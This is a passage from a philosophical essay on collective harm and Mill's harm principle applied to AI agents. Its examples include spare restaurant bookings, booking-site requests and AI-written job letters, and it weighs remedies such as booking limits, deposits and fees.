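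Nefsky shows in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that the argument is a problem for other moral theories as well as for consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that we must never treat people merely as means. If a torturer accepts $50 to turn the dial and the turn adds nothing to the pain, it is unclear how the torturer has treated the victim as a means, or treated the victim in any way at all.

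An equal share of a group's result can be very different from what one member's act achieves. For this reason, Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects dividing the total harm so that each torturer is responsible for a thousandth of the agony. In an example he takes from Parfit, five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have done it. Dividing the total credits each person with five lives, which implies that the fifth person should join the other four instead of going elsewhere to save a stranger who will otherwise die. But the 25 will live either way, and only the stranger's life depends on the fifth person's choice.

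### One expected minute per request

Kagan thinks the torturers and people like them are wrong to assume that their acts make no difference. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases don't affect how many chickens farms raise. But each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average a purchase adds one chicken.

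The same calculation works for agents' requests. Suppose a booking site freezes after every thousandth request, and 100 people who are using it then lose ten minutes each, or 1,000 minutes in total. A sender who can't know where their request falls has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the freeze, so the expected cost to other people is

1/1,000 × 1,000 minutes = 1 minute.

If an agent sends 50 requests to save its user ten minutes, it takes up 50 minutes of strangers' time on average. There is a 95% chance that nothing bad happens, so the user is unlikely to notice a problem.

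In general, if *n* similar acts together do harm *B* and bring benefits *g*, each act brings a benefit of *g*/*n* and has a 1 in *n* chance of causing the whole harm. Its expected effect is

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*,

which is negative whenever the total harm is larger than the total benefit. On these assumptions, an act that is bad when everyone does it is also bad, on average, when one person does it.

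Kagan shows that whether a sender makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether that sender was the thousandth. If exactly 1,000 requests arrive, any one of the senders could have prevented the freeze by holding back. If 1,400 arrive, nobody could have prevented it alone, because another request would have become the thousandth. One sender therefore makes a difference only if the total is an exact multiple of 1,000. A sender who has no idea what the total will be should put the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000, which again gives one expected minute.

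Kagan accepts an exception for people who know that their act won't trigger anything. A shopper who somehow learns that other customers will buy exactly 66 chickens today can buy the 67th without affecting the butcher's order. This exception may apply to agents more often than to people, because agents can check availability in seconds. But an agent that finds 150 free tables on Tuesday for the coming Friday doesn't yet know enough to use the exception, because those tables may all be booked by then. If it finds the same number at nine on Friday evening, it can be fairly sure that a spare booking won't keep anyone else from getting a table.

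The torturers are a harder case, because no single notch seems to trigger anything. Kagan claims that one must, because the victim says "no" when asked about pain at the start and "yes" at the end, so the answer has to change at some notch. That notch must feel different from the one before, and any torturer might be the one who turns it.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, replies that the victim's answer can change without any such difference. The victim may say that one notch feels just like the one before it and also that it now hurts. Similarly, you may be unable to tell the first of three shades of a color from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third differ. If pain is like this, no torturer has even a small chance of making a difference that the victim can feel.

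This dispute matters less for agents, because they mostly take time or places from strangers, who can lose these without feeling it. Kagan allows that imperceptible harms may be real when something other than experience matters. The extra caller to the helpline, for instance, makes each person in the queue wait six seconds longer, which they may not notice. The delay may not matter to many of them, but a few will miss a train because of it.

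### Systems with slack

The calculation for the booking site assumes that every request is equally likely to be the one that causes the freeze. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that this is often false, because real systems have slack. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One customer can therefore cause him to print 5,000 more, but only if he sells exactly 18,001.

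For Kagan's reasoning to work here, the chance of this would have to be about 1 in 5,000, but it is far smaller. If Richard's sales follow a bell curve and fall within his usual range in 95% of months, the chance is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt is then practically zero. Likewise, if a booking site can handle 2,000 requests an hour and has never received more than 1,200, the harm from one extra request is negligible.

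Budolfson thinks that meat production and electricity are like Richard's business, with buffers at every stage between the customer and the producer. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree that buffers can stop a particular purchase from affecting production but deny that they usually do. They start from an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effects of those million purchases must add up to 760,000 chickens, an average of 0.76 per purchase. A shopper can claim to have almost no effect only if something about their own purchase makes it matter much less than the others.

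Uncertainty about the total has a similar effect. Suppose production doesn't respond to most purchases but responds sharply to a few. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens other people will buy has to average over both possibilities. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even a shopper who is 95% sure of the year's national total to within 20 million chickens should expect one purchase to add at least 0.68 of a chicken to production.

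They also point out that waste alone doesn't stop one person's purchases from making a difference. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell wastes many of them, but its order still rises and falls with its sales. And if nine in ten messages between shops and farms get lost, the effect of a million purchases shrinks by the same proportion as the effect of one. Large changes in demand do change production, so most of the messages must get through.

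When slack really prevents one person from doing harm, it often prevents a group from doing harm too. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person needn't change their behavior apply equally to many people together. For example, if the booking site can take 800 more requests an hour than it has ever received, 100 users could each send a few more without hurting anyone.

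Budolfson agrees with Isaacs and colleagues that the answer depends on what a person can know about the total. With agents, past totals may be a poor guide. Richard has years of steady sales to rely on, but agent traffic to online shops rose sharply within weeks, by Cheq's count. Neither the people running a site nor a user's agent can safely assume that a site with plenty of room in September will have room in December. The chance of crossing a threshold is therefore larger than old records would suggest, though it may still be small for most sites.

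### Acting as part of a group

In response to the case of the torturers, Parfit suggested that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This fits most people's judgment of the torturers.

Nefsky objects that it doesn't explain who belongs to the set. If turning the dial adds nothing to the victim's pain, a torturer can deny being part of the group that causes it. Appeals to fairness have the same problem. Suppose several people are pushing a car uphill, and one of them is so weak that pushing doesn't move the car any faster or make the work easier for the others. That person may owe the group some other help, but useless pushing can't be a fair share of the work.

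In a later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) considers the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren's proposal that anyone who adds to the quantity that causes a harm or benefit takes part in what the group does. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passerby has $5, another has $10 and a third has only a quarter. Together, the first two can buy three bars. Adding the quarter would bring the total to $15.25, which isn't enough for another bar, yet the proposal implies that the third person has a moral reason to put it in.

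Nefsky holds that an act can help bring about an outcome, and so matter, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. In another case from Parfit, 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only one more drop, too little to feel, but on Nefsky's view pouring it in can still help. People have more reason to pour when it is still uncertain whether the cart will be filled. If a machine is certain to fill it anyway, that reason disappears or becomes much weaker.

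This fits the way many people think about voting or saving water. But it is hard to explain what progress amounts to if no single pint makes anyone less thirsty. Someone who accepts the torturer's first premise will say it amounts to nothing.

Spiekermann rejects that premise more directly. He thinks we shouldn't hold other people's acts fixed when they are still free to choose. Suppose the victim never feels one notch but always feels two. Any two torturers can then make a noticeable difference together. As long as there is some chance that both will turn the dial and some chance that neither will, turning it adds to the expected harm they do together.

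On this view, the last torturer does nothing wrong if the other 999 have already turned the dial and can't turn it back. Parfit was inclined to disagree. Spiekermann's answer seems right if all that matters is what the victim will feel, but many people would still think badly of someone who turned the dial after seeing what the earlier turns had done.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, thinks people have a duty to hold back when serious harm is close and holding back could help prevent it. They also have a longer-term duty to work toward a body with the power to prevent the harm reliably and fairly, since many people will ignore a moral rule that nobody enforces. An agent's user could meet the first duty by telling the agent to hold only one table, and the second by supporting a limit on bookings.

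### When an extra request takes someone's place

Some of the harm agents do can be explained without this theory, because in a full system an extra request takes a place that somebody else would have had. When one user's agent sent the plumber four extra messages, each of the other 99 senders lost about 0.04 of a reply, which seems as harmless as turning the dial one notch.

The plumber sends whole replies, so by the evening about four people who would otherwise have had an answer don't have one. Nobody can identify them, because the plumber chose at random which messages to answer. The sender has still done them ordinary harm, which they will notice but can't trace back to the sender.

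In the restaurant town, the effect of one diner's spare bookings depends on how many other parties use agents. The town has 400 tables and 300 parties. Each agent tries to hold three tables, and agents book before people do.

| Parties with an agent | Parties left without a table | Extra parties who could eat if one diner gave up two spare tables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 |

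With 30 agents, the town has enough tables for everyone, and the extra bookings hurt nobody. With 100, the agents hold 300 tables and leave 100 for the other 200 parties, so each extra booking leaves one more party without a table. The same is true for any number of agents from 51 to 133.

With 150 agents each seeking a table, the town has 50 too few, so another agent takes any table that one diner gives up. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* examines this problem, called pre-emption, in which someone else would have brought about the same result anyway. A pre-empted act may have no expected effect, even if very small acts usually have some.

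A diner who doesn't know how many agents there are can still judge whether to hold spare tables by the expected harm. If every number from 1 to 300 seems equally likely, there is a 28% chance that the number is between 51 and 133, where two spare tables make two parties miss dinner. The expected harm is a little more than half a missed dinner, which is a lot of harm just to let one diner decide late. But if the diner knows that half the town uses agents, the expected harm falls to zero. By this standard, holding spare tables is easier to excuse once the practice is common enough to leave half the town without dinner.

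Spiekermann's approach avoids this. At 150 agents, 26 diners would have to give up their spare tables before any became free for other parties. Each diner belongs to many possible groups of 26. As long as the other 25 in a group might also give up their spare tables, any diner who keeps theirs adds to the harm the group may do together. The chance that the other 25 would give up their tables depends on whether the diners can coordinate, and it is remote if each has to decide alone.

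A company that supplies many of the agents can make a difference by itself. If one company runs 75 of the town's 150 agents and limits each to one table, the town's agents together will take 300 tables instead of 400, and 100 more parties can eat. Most agent traffic to shops comes from very few companies, so one company's decision about how its agents behave can have effects that no single user's decision could.

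### When a system has room until it doesn't

When a system has spare capacity, extra requests harm no one until the total reaches a limit, as with the town with 30 agents and the booking site that never fills up. The expected harm of one request depends on how close the total is to that limit and how sure the sender can be about that. Users may not learn that a system has filled up until it fails.

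People's decisions can also create thresholds. For example, the maintainers of cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving too many poor AI-written ones. Each useless report took up some of a maintainer's time. It also had a small chance of being the one that persuaded the maintainers to end the rewards for everyone, including honest researchers.

Kahn adds that some harms occur only when several different kinds of act combine. A newcomer may fail to get freelance work because other applicants use AI to write their letters, the employer therefore relies on reviews, and the site gives newcomers no other way to prove their ability. Asking applicants to write their own letters would change only one of these causes, and it may not be the easiest one to change.

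### When nobody can say what one act did

The hardest cases involve losses spread across many people, such as declining trust. On Freelancer.com, an AI writing tool made well-tailored letters less valuable even to applicants who wrote their own. But no letter took a place from another the way a spare booking does, and employers probably lost trust in the letters gradually rather than once the number written with AI reached some threshold.

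*Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that in cases without a sharp cutoff, it may be indeterminate whether one contribution plays any causal role at all. If so, even someone who knew everything about the employers and the letters couldn't say whether one letter had reduced trust, because there would be no fact about whether it had. It would then be unclear how to begin Kagan's calculation, which needs a probability that the letter made a difference.

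*Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), from the same blog as the post about slack, takes the opposite view of small contributions to climate change. If a large quantity does harm and a small one doesn't, some increase along the way must do harm or raise the risk of it. The post gives the example of ice, which needs at least 275 water molecules to form its crystal structure, so adding one molecule to 274 others can make ice possible.

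This is convincing for physical changes and definite decisions. An employer either invites an applicant to a chat or doesn't, and one more suspicious letter earlier in the pile could sometimes change that decision. It is less convincing for trust, which may have no exact level. Isaacs and colleagues argue that vagueness doesn't make an effect negligible, since we can know that a quantity isn't tiny without being able to give it an exact value. That helps only if we can estimate what one more act does, as we can for chickens, and nobody has such an estimate for trust in letters.

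Researchers can still measure the practice's overall effect, as Cui and colleagues did on Freelancer.com. Dividing the total loss by the number of AI-written letters would give an average, but an applicant who used the tool once couldn't learn from that average how much harm, if any, their own letter had done.

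## Whether the boundary holds at scale

Each of a thousand people can have an agent do something harmless, and together they can cause serious harm. This suggests an argument that the harm principle breaks down once many people use agents:

1. The harm principle protects any act that harms no one except the person who does it.
2. Each user's delegated act, taken alone, harms no one else.
3. So the principle protects each of these acts.
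4. Together, the acts do serious harm to other people.
5. Society can prevent that harm only by restricting the acts.
6. So society must either allow the harm or forbid what the principle protects.

Steps 3 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who wants to defend the principle has to reject at least one of steps 1, 2, 4 and 5.

### Testing the steps

The words "taken alone" in step 2 are ambiguous. In the restaurant town, a diner who holds two spare tables does no harm if nobody else holds any. But if 99 other diners already hold spare tables, the same act makes two parties miss dinner. Mill judged acts in their circumstances, which is why he treated an opinion printed in a newspaper differently from the same opinion voiced to an angry mob. If other people's bookings count among the circumstances, step 2 is false for many of the acts that cause concern.

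Another agent would still take some of the things a user gives up, such as a diner's spare restaurant booking in a town with 150 agents.

In such cases, the answer depends on step 1. *Harm Principles* (2015) points out that philosophers have defended many different principles under that name. Only principles that require the restricted act itself to be harmful have trouble with "remote" harm, meaning harm that an act leads to through a further event, such as another person's choice. If Mill's principle is about preventing harm, as Lyons reads it, step 1 is false, because being harmless doesn't by itself protect an act. The principle is then no objection to a booking limit that would let more people have dinner.

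Punishing someone may require more than this. *Harm Principles* discusses the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who think the law should punish an act only if it is also wrongful. When other people help to cause a harm, we then have to explain why that harm makes one person's act wrong. It is hard to explain why the first diner in town to hold a spare table acts wrongly. It becomes easier after the town announces a limit, because a diner who breaks it keeps an advantage that everyone else has given up.

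Step 4 fails when users harm only themselves, or when other people lose only a fair contest. Step 5 leaves out private rules. A restaurant that asks for a deposit sets terms for its own tables, and diners who dislike the terms can eat elsewhere. The harm principle limits coercion by law and public opinion, so it doesn't rule out the deposit. But private rules won't help if nobody owns what people are using up, such as employers' trust in letters, or if the owner doesn't mind the harm.

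### Mill on the nine-hour day

Mill knew that people can each act sensibly and still get a result that none of them wants. His *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) lists several exceptions to the rule that government should leave people alone. In one, people agree about what is good for them but need a law "to give effect to that judgment".

His example is a trade in which everyone works ten hours a day. He supposes that if all the workers cut their day to nine hours, they would still earn about the same. If the daily wage is ten shillings, one worker's choices look roughly like this:

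| One worker's day | Pay if the others work ten hours | Pay if the others work nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours | 10 shillings | about 11 shillings |
| Nine hours | 9 shillings, or no job | 10 shillings |

A worker who values an hour's rest at less than a shilling will work ten hours whatever the others do. Everyone therefore works ten hours for ten shillings, although they would all prefer nine hours for the same money. A mutual promise to stop after nine hours wouldn't be enough, because each worker would still gain by breaking it.

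Mill would have liked a shorter working day to be a custom that anyone was free to ignore. If only a few people worked longer, they would earn more and do no harm. But he expected so many to work the extra hour that everyone would eventually have to work ten hours again for the old wage. The restaurant town could also tolerate some exceptions, since 50 parties could each hold three tables and everyone would still eat. But the other 250 parties would want three tables too, and there aren't enough for every party to hold three.

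Mill used the example of a nine-hour law only to show how people might need the law's help to do what they all want. He wrote that nobody in the country had demanded such a law, and that he "certainly should not, in present circumstances, recommend" it. Anyone who uses his argument to limit agents therefore has to show that the users would be better off and that they generally think so.

Mill supported a colonial scheme that relied on the same reasoning. Edward Gibbon Wakefield proposed a fairly high price for unoccupied land, so that new settlers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. Mill thought all the settlers would gain from a steady supply of hired labor, but none would gain by waiting alone. However, Indigenous people often lived on the land that colonial governments called unoccupied, and Mill left their interests out of his calculation. The scheme shows that a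 rule can suit everyone who competes for something and still harm outsiders.

Mill's exception fits a contest among users, such as the one in which all ten rivals had paid for agents. It fits the restaurant town less well, because people without agents suffer most of the harm there. The town can justify a limit by pointing to the missed dinners, whether or not agent users agree that they want one.

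A nine-hour law would also coerce workers who really prefer ten hours and eleven shillings. Mill doesn't explain how this fits with his principle of liberty. The best answer is probably that such workers eventually force longer hours on others, so the law is justified because it prevents that harm rather than because it gives everyone what they want.

### A no-harm rule in games

The workers face what economists call a prisoners' dilemma, which many economists see as a reason for government to step in. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2022) argue that people could escape the dilemma without a law if they all followed a version of Mill's principle.

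Suppose two applicants can each write their own letter or use an agent. If both write their own, each gets a payoff of 3. If both use agents, each gets 2. If only one uses an agent, that applicant gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better with an agent whatever the other does, so in the usual analysis both use one and get 2.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail instead let the players take turns, starting from a reference outcome. A player can change their own choice, pass, or propose to stay at the current outcome, which takes effect when a second player also stays. The no-harm rule forbids a player to stay at any outcome that leaves another player worse off than at the reference outcome.

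If both applicants start with agents, their reference payoffs are 2 each. The first gives up the agent, which temporarily changes the payoffs to 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The second would like to stay there but can't, because that would leave the first with 1 instead of 2. The second therefore does best to give up the agent too, which brings both to 3, where they stay. The first applicant can foresee this and so can safely make the first move.

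Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that in games where players are never indifferent between outcomes, farsighted players who follow the no-harm rule always reach a Pareto efficient outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. They conclude that a prisoners' dilemma alone is not a reason for government action. In their view, the reason to act is that people don't follow the rule, perhaps because it is too demanding or because they disagree about the reference point.

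An efficient outcome may still be unfair. Suppose one applicant starts with an agent and the other starts without one. Their reference payoffs are then 4 and 1. The rule blocks a move to 3 each because it would leave the first applicant worse off, so whoever gets an agent first keeps the advantage. In a real dispute, agent users would probably want harm measured against the present arrangement, and everyone else would want it measured against the one before agents.

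Foresight also matters, because the reference point changes whenever a player decides to stay. In one of the paper's examples, two shortsighted players start with 2 each. The first accepts an outcome that gives them 0 and the second player 3, which becomes the new reference point. The second later accepts an outcome that gives them 0 and the first player 1. Under the rule, neither has harmed the other, but both end up worse off than they started. In the restaurant town, each party would have to foresee the choices of 299 others. Agents might calculate this better than people, but they would still need to agree on where to start.

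### A boundary that moves with the adoption share

In *On Liberty*, Mill comes closest to making what a person may do depend on numbers when he discusses having children. He writes that in a country that is overpopulated, or at risk of it, having more than a few children is "a serious offence" against everyone who lives by working, because the extra workers lower wages. He concludes that a law forbidding couples to marry if they can't support a family doesn't violate liberty, though it might be unwise.

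One more child has no noticeable effect on a country's wages, yet Mill counts having a large family as harmful to other workers when the country is crowded enough. So he can't have thought that society must put up with every harm too small to trace to one person. This supports letting a spare booking lose its protection as more people use agents. Mill also included countries that were only at risk of overcrowding, which suggests that he would let the town act shortly before it ran out of tables.

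This passage is hard to reconcile with Mill's defense of competition earlier in the same chapter, since the children cause harm by competing for work. Perhaps he thought that competition among existing workers served the general interest but adding more workers didn't. That would support Saunders's view that Mill opposes interfering in contests because leaving them alone works better, not because losing is harmless.

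The passage also shows the risk of letting the boundary move. Few people today would let a state stop the poor from marrying. Almost any private decision would affect other people if enough people made it, so a government relying on a bad forecast could use this reasoning to restrict many such decisions.

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill applies a related idea to personal morality. He argues that people should sometimes refrain from an act that would be beneficial if done once, because it belongs to a class that "if practised generally, would be generally injurious". On this view, a considerate user would tell an agent to hold only one table, even on a night when the town has plenty free.

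The answer to "what if everyone did this?" depends on how we describe the action. If all 300 parties held three tables each, they would need 900, so holding spare tables fails the test. But a policy of holding spare tables only while fewer than 50 other parties do so passes, however many people adopt it. It would also be disastrous if everyone became a dentist, yet dentists do nothing wrong, because most people will choose other work. The test therefore gives a person a good reason to refrain only if many others are likely to do the same thing, which is more likely when their agents have the same settings.

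A boundary that depends on other people's choices is also hard for any one person to see. A diner can't count the town's agents before booking. Mill thought people's dealings with one another mostly need general rules, so that they "may know what they have to expect". Water companies solve a similar problem in a drought by announcing a hosepipe ban. Gardeners don't have to measure the reservoir to know whether they can water, and the ban applies equally to those who watered every night and those who never did.

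A new agent user may complain that earlier users filled the restaurants and that newcomers now have to bear the consequences. But Mill also says that each person must bear a share, fixed "on some equitable principle", of the sacrifices needed to protect others from injury. Saunders suggests in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that this duty explains why society can make people testify in court or carry out easy rescues. An equal limit on bookings would spread the burden similarly, though missed dinners are much less serious than the injuries Mill seems to have had in mind.

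Mill's *Principles* adds the safeguard that, unless a ban is absolutely necessary, people of ordinary good intentions must at least be open to believing that they shouldn't want to do what it forbids. Most diners would probably accept that they shouldn't want to book tables they will never use, but they would be less likely to accept that they shouldn't want help with a letter to a welfare office.

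### When every side can plead harm

Harcourt (1999) argues in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that the harm principle no longer separates conduct the law may restrict from conduct it must leave alone. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighborhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars. Supporters of such measures used to argue that drinking was immoral, and opponents could reply that it harmed nobody else. Chicago's mayor instead talked about home values, children and the quality of life. People who wanted to legalize marijuana had once called its use a victimless crime, but by the 1990s they were emphasizing the harm done by the war on drugs.

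Harcourt thinks nearly every proposal now passes Mill's test, because its supporters can always find a plausible harm. The test then gives no way to compare the harms on each side. Feinberg offered some guidance on minor harms, probabilities and harms that add up, but he accepted that legislators must weigh conflicting interests using their fallible judgment.

Aggregate effects make this problem worse, because almost any popular activity burdens somebody. In the restaurant town, owners could say that spare bookings cost them income. Agent companies could reply that a limit would hurt disabled customers who rely on agents to find an accessible table.

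However, Harcourt studied how people argue, and a claim of harm can be false. Rudolph Giuliani, then New York's mayor, defended strict policing of graffiti and public drinking by arguing that disorder leads to murders and robberies. A court could ask for evidence of this, just as it could ask the restaurants to count their empty tables. If half the town's parties use agents, a limit of one booking takes away 150 parties' chance to decide late and lets another 150 have dinner. Most people wouldn't find this comparison hard. Harcourt's objection is more serious when the harms are of different kinds or nobody can measure them.

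*Harm Principles* adds that any harm principle is compatible with many other limits on the law. A principle that only rules out some bans can still be useful, even if legislators need other principles to choose among the rest. In *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, Smith (2004) thinks the principle mostly causes confusion and gives advocates an unfair rhetorical advantage, and he would like to retire it. But retiring it would leave people with less protection from bans based on mere disapproval. For example, some people may think it lazy to have an agent plan a vacation, but Mill's principle gives a clear reason not to ban it.

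### Ripstein's alternative

Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, wants to keep Mill's idea that individuals are sovereign over themselves but abandon the harm principle. One problem he raises is that some acts seem wrong even though they do no harm. If a stranger enters your house while you are away and leaves everything as it was, you may be no worse off, but most people think the law may forbid it. According to *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), such critics argue that a principle of sovereignty makes appeals to harm unnecessary.

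Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* develops a related view from Immanuel Kant's political philosophy, that being free means being independent of other people's choices. Someone can interfere with your freedom by taking away your means, by using them for purposes you don't share, or by making you pursue such purposes yourself. A slave whose kind master grants every request is still unfree, because every choice depends on the master. But freedom doesn't require getting what you want, so you are no less free if someone else buys the last loaf of bread.

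On this view, a diner who books a table without intending to use it probably wrongs the restaurant by using its property on false terms, whether one diner in town has an agent or all of them do. A family that finds every table taken has no complaint against the other diners, because it hasn't lost anything that belonged to it.

The boundary therefore does not move as a larger share of people use agents, which makes it easier to apply than Mill's. But it also means that half the town could be unable to get a restaurant table without anyone having wronged them. If the restaurants charged deposits high enough to cover an empty table, they would have no complaint either, and people might still be unable to get a table.

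Ripstein's view leaves room for public rules. He argues that without a state, people would remain subject to one another's arbitrary force, even if everyone acted in good faith. The limits on what people may do must also bind everyone in the same way. This seems to let a state set equal terms for using the roads and courts it runs, but it gives less support to a rule about tables in private restaurants.

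### The provider's choice

When a company sets an agent to hold three restaurant tables by default, that one decision affects everyone who uses the agent. Suppose the default saves each user one minute and takes two minutes from strangers. A user who leaves it on does about as much harm as someone who is slow to pay at a supermarket. If ten million users' agents each do this once, strangers lose 20 million minutes, or about 38 years.

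The company can't say that its act is too small to matter, and it can see totals that its users can't, such as how many of its agents are trying to book in the same town. Mill wrote in *What Utilitarianism Is* that most people need to think only about the few individuals their actions affect. He expected only those "the influence of whose actions extends to society in general" to consider the public habitually. He estimated that one person in a thousand ever has the chance to do good on such a scale, but product managers at large agent companies have that chance every working day.

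Offering an agent to the public is also trade, so Mill would let society regulate it unless the real aim was to stop buyers from getting something. Changing a default needn't stop them from getting anything. A family that wants to hold two tables because a grandparent may be too ill to travel could still tell its agent to do so. Users who deliberately change the setting are more responsible for the result.

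The effects also have to be foreseeable. A company might not have guessed that a one-sentence warning would cause the jam in the traffic experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. But before release it could run fifty copies of its own agent in a simulation, as the researchers did, and it would then be hard to argue that the jam was unforeseeable.

Treating the provider's default as a single act works less well with many small providers. If a hundred companies each supply 1% of the agents, each can say that its default makes little difference. Competition also discourages low limits, because a company whose agents hold one table may lose customers to one whose agents hold three. Its position resembles that of the worker who wants to go home after nine hours. Even if all the companies would prefer a lower limit, they may need a common rule before any of them can adopt it.

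### Four cases

The table applies three of these ideas to restaurant bookings, driving, job applications and letters to officials.

| Case | Harm that a rule might prevent | What changes as more people use agents | Who could complain, on Ripstein's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant tables | Missed dinners | Other diners start to miss out once more than a sixth of parties have agents | The restaurant, if a diner never intended to come |
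| Route choice | Longer trips and traffic on side streets | Similar agents may all choose the same road | No driver, but the state can set terms for using the road |
| Job applications | Wasted effort and less informative letters | Employers rely less on every letter | The employer, if a letter contains lies |
| Letters to officials | Delays for other people | Officials have more to read | No other writer, but everyone can expect equal terms |

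The restaurant case shows why it is better to judge a rule by what it prevents than by each booking separately. If the law could restrict a booking only when that booking did harm, then starting with the 134th agent it would again have to protect spare bookings, just as the harm was getting worse. A booking limit avoids this, and it takes little from diners as long as it covers only tables they don't intend to use.

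In driving, what helps the user can also help other people. In the jammed traffic game, if only one driver switches roads, that driver saves more than an hour, and the other drivers save about as much in total. If someone can advise a few drivers to switch, coercion is unnecessary, and Mill's principle never restricted advice. It would be even better if the provider stopped giving every driver the same answer, since no user chose to have an agent that behaves like everyone else's.

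If an app sends drivers down a quiet street to save a minute each, the residents have to live with the traffic, and the drivers have no reason to stop using the street. The first few cars do no noticeable harm, but a thousand a day may keep children from playing outside. A town can close the street to through traffic without deciding exactly how many cars are too many, and each driver loses only a minute.

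Job applications are a harder case, and Harcourt's objection is strongest here. A ban on AI help might protect applicants who write their own letters, but it would hurt good workers who write poorly. A limit on applications would hurt newcomers who need many attempts to get their first job. Few people think it's wrong to want help with an application, so a ban would also fail Mill's test of ordinary conscience. The case for using the law against honest applications is weak on current evidence, since the total loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation was small and hiring sites can set their own limits.

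Letters to officials involve a more important liberty, and the delays can be more serious. Someone waiting for a court to decide on welfare benefits may be unable to pay the rent. But the letters that cause the delay may come from people in the same position, so a strict limit could hurt the people it is meant to help. The moving boundary is least attractive here, because a tenant with forty pages of real evidence would lose the right to send them all when other people's agents write too much.

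Officials can also help without restricting anyone. Mill's *Principles* distinguishes commands from services that a government provides while leaving people free to do as they like. Hiring more staff to read letters would infringe nobody's liberty, apart from the taxes that pay for it. An agent provider could also do a good deal without any law. If its agents send 10,000 letters of twenty pages each and officials need a minute per page, a default limit of five pages would save officials 2,500 hours, and the tenant could still tell the agent to send all forty pages.

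## Prices, limits and bargaining as remedies

### Charging for the cost to others

Left to choose between Pigou's two roads, every driver takes the narrow one, although the average trip would be shorter if half of them took the wide road, which always takes an hour. Pigou's remedy was to charge people for the costs they impose on others. If a fraction *x* of the drivers use the narrow road, one more driver adds a total of *x* hours to the others' trips. At the best split, *x* is 1/2, so the charge should equal the value of half an hour. For drivers who value their time at $20 an hour, that is a $10 toll. Taking the narrow road then costs a driver

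$20*x* + $10

in time and money, and taking the wide road costs $20. The two are equal when half the drivers use each road, so the toll produces the split that a planner would choose.

The toll alone makes no driver better off. Drivers on the narrow road save half an hour but pay exactly what that time is worth to them, while those on the wide road still drive for an hour. The whole gain is the toll money, and if the town shares it out equally, everyone is $5 better off than before. Who benefits from a fee therefore depends heavily on who gets the revenue.

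Fees like this change behavior. When Stockholm ran a trial in 2006 that charged drivers to cross into the city center, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. It rose when the trial ended and fell again after the charge returned in 2007. The evidence for agents comes from simulations. In one by Strange Loop Canon, prices recovered most of the welfare lost to congestion. Shahidi and colleagues think social media sites may start charging for each post, since an agent can otherwise write thousands.

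The usual objection to fees is that they favor the rich. A consultant may pay $30 to hold a table in case a meeting finishes early, while a cleaner can't afford $30 to book one for a parent's birthday. In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman found that prices are better than equal rations at getting goods to the people who need them most when needs differ a lot and incomes don't, and that rations are better in the opposite case.

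A restaurant can avoid much of this problem by taking a deposit and returning it to everyone who turns up. The cleaner who turns up then pays nothing in the end, while the consultant who doesn't pays for the empty table. People with very little money may still be unable to spare $30 for a week.

Deposits could also discourage careless messages. Suppose the maintainers of cURL had asked for $10 with every report of a security flaw and returned it if the flaw was real. An expert who is right four times out of five would lose $2 per report on average. Someone forwarding AI-written reports, of which one in 25 describes a real flaw, would lose $9.60. The expert would have to trust the maintainers' verdict, though, and a talented teenager without a bank card couldn't report anything.

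Fees are least suitable for letters to courts and welfare offices. US federal courts charge $405 to start a civil case but let people who can't afford it apply for a waiver. The waiver keeps the fee from shutting out some of the people who most need a court, but it also means the fee does little to discourage extra cases from people who qualify. Lawsuits by people without lawyers have risen sharply despite the fee.

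Setting the right fee is also difficult. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) examine taxes on AI companies, such as a tax on the electricity their data centers use. They warn that the harm may be hard to measure, that the cost may fall on someone other than the intended taxpayer, and that companies may move to places with lower taxes.

All three problems apply to agents. In the restaurant town, a spare booking does other people no harm when 30 parties have agents, but deprives them of a whole dinner when 100 do. A fixed fee would therefore be too high on a quiet Tuesday or too low on Valentine's Day. A fee that changed by the hour would confuse people, but their agents could easily keep up.

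If a site charges an agent company ten cents per request and the company sells unlimited use for $20 a month, the fee gives the company a reason to reduce requests but gives its users none. The company may therefore set a limit. Users who dislike the limit could switch to an open-source agent on their own laptop, and the site may find it harder to charge them.

### Limits on how much each person can do

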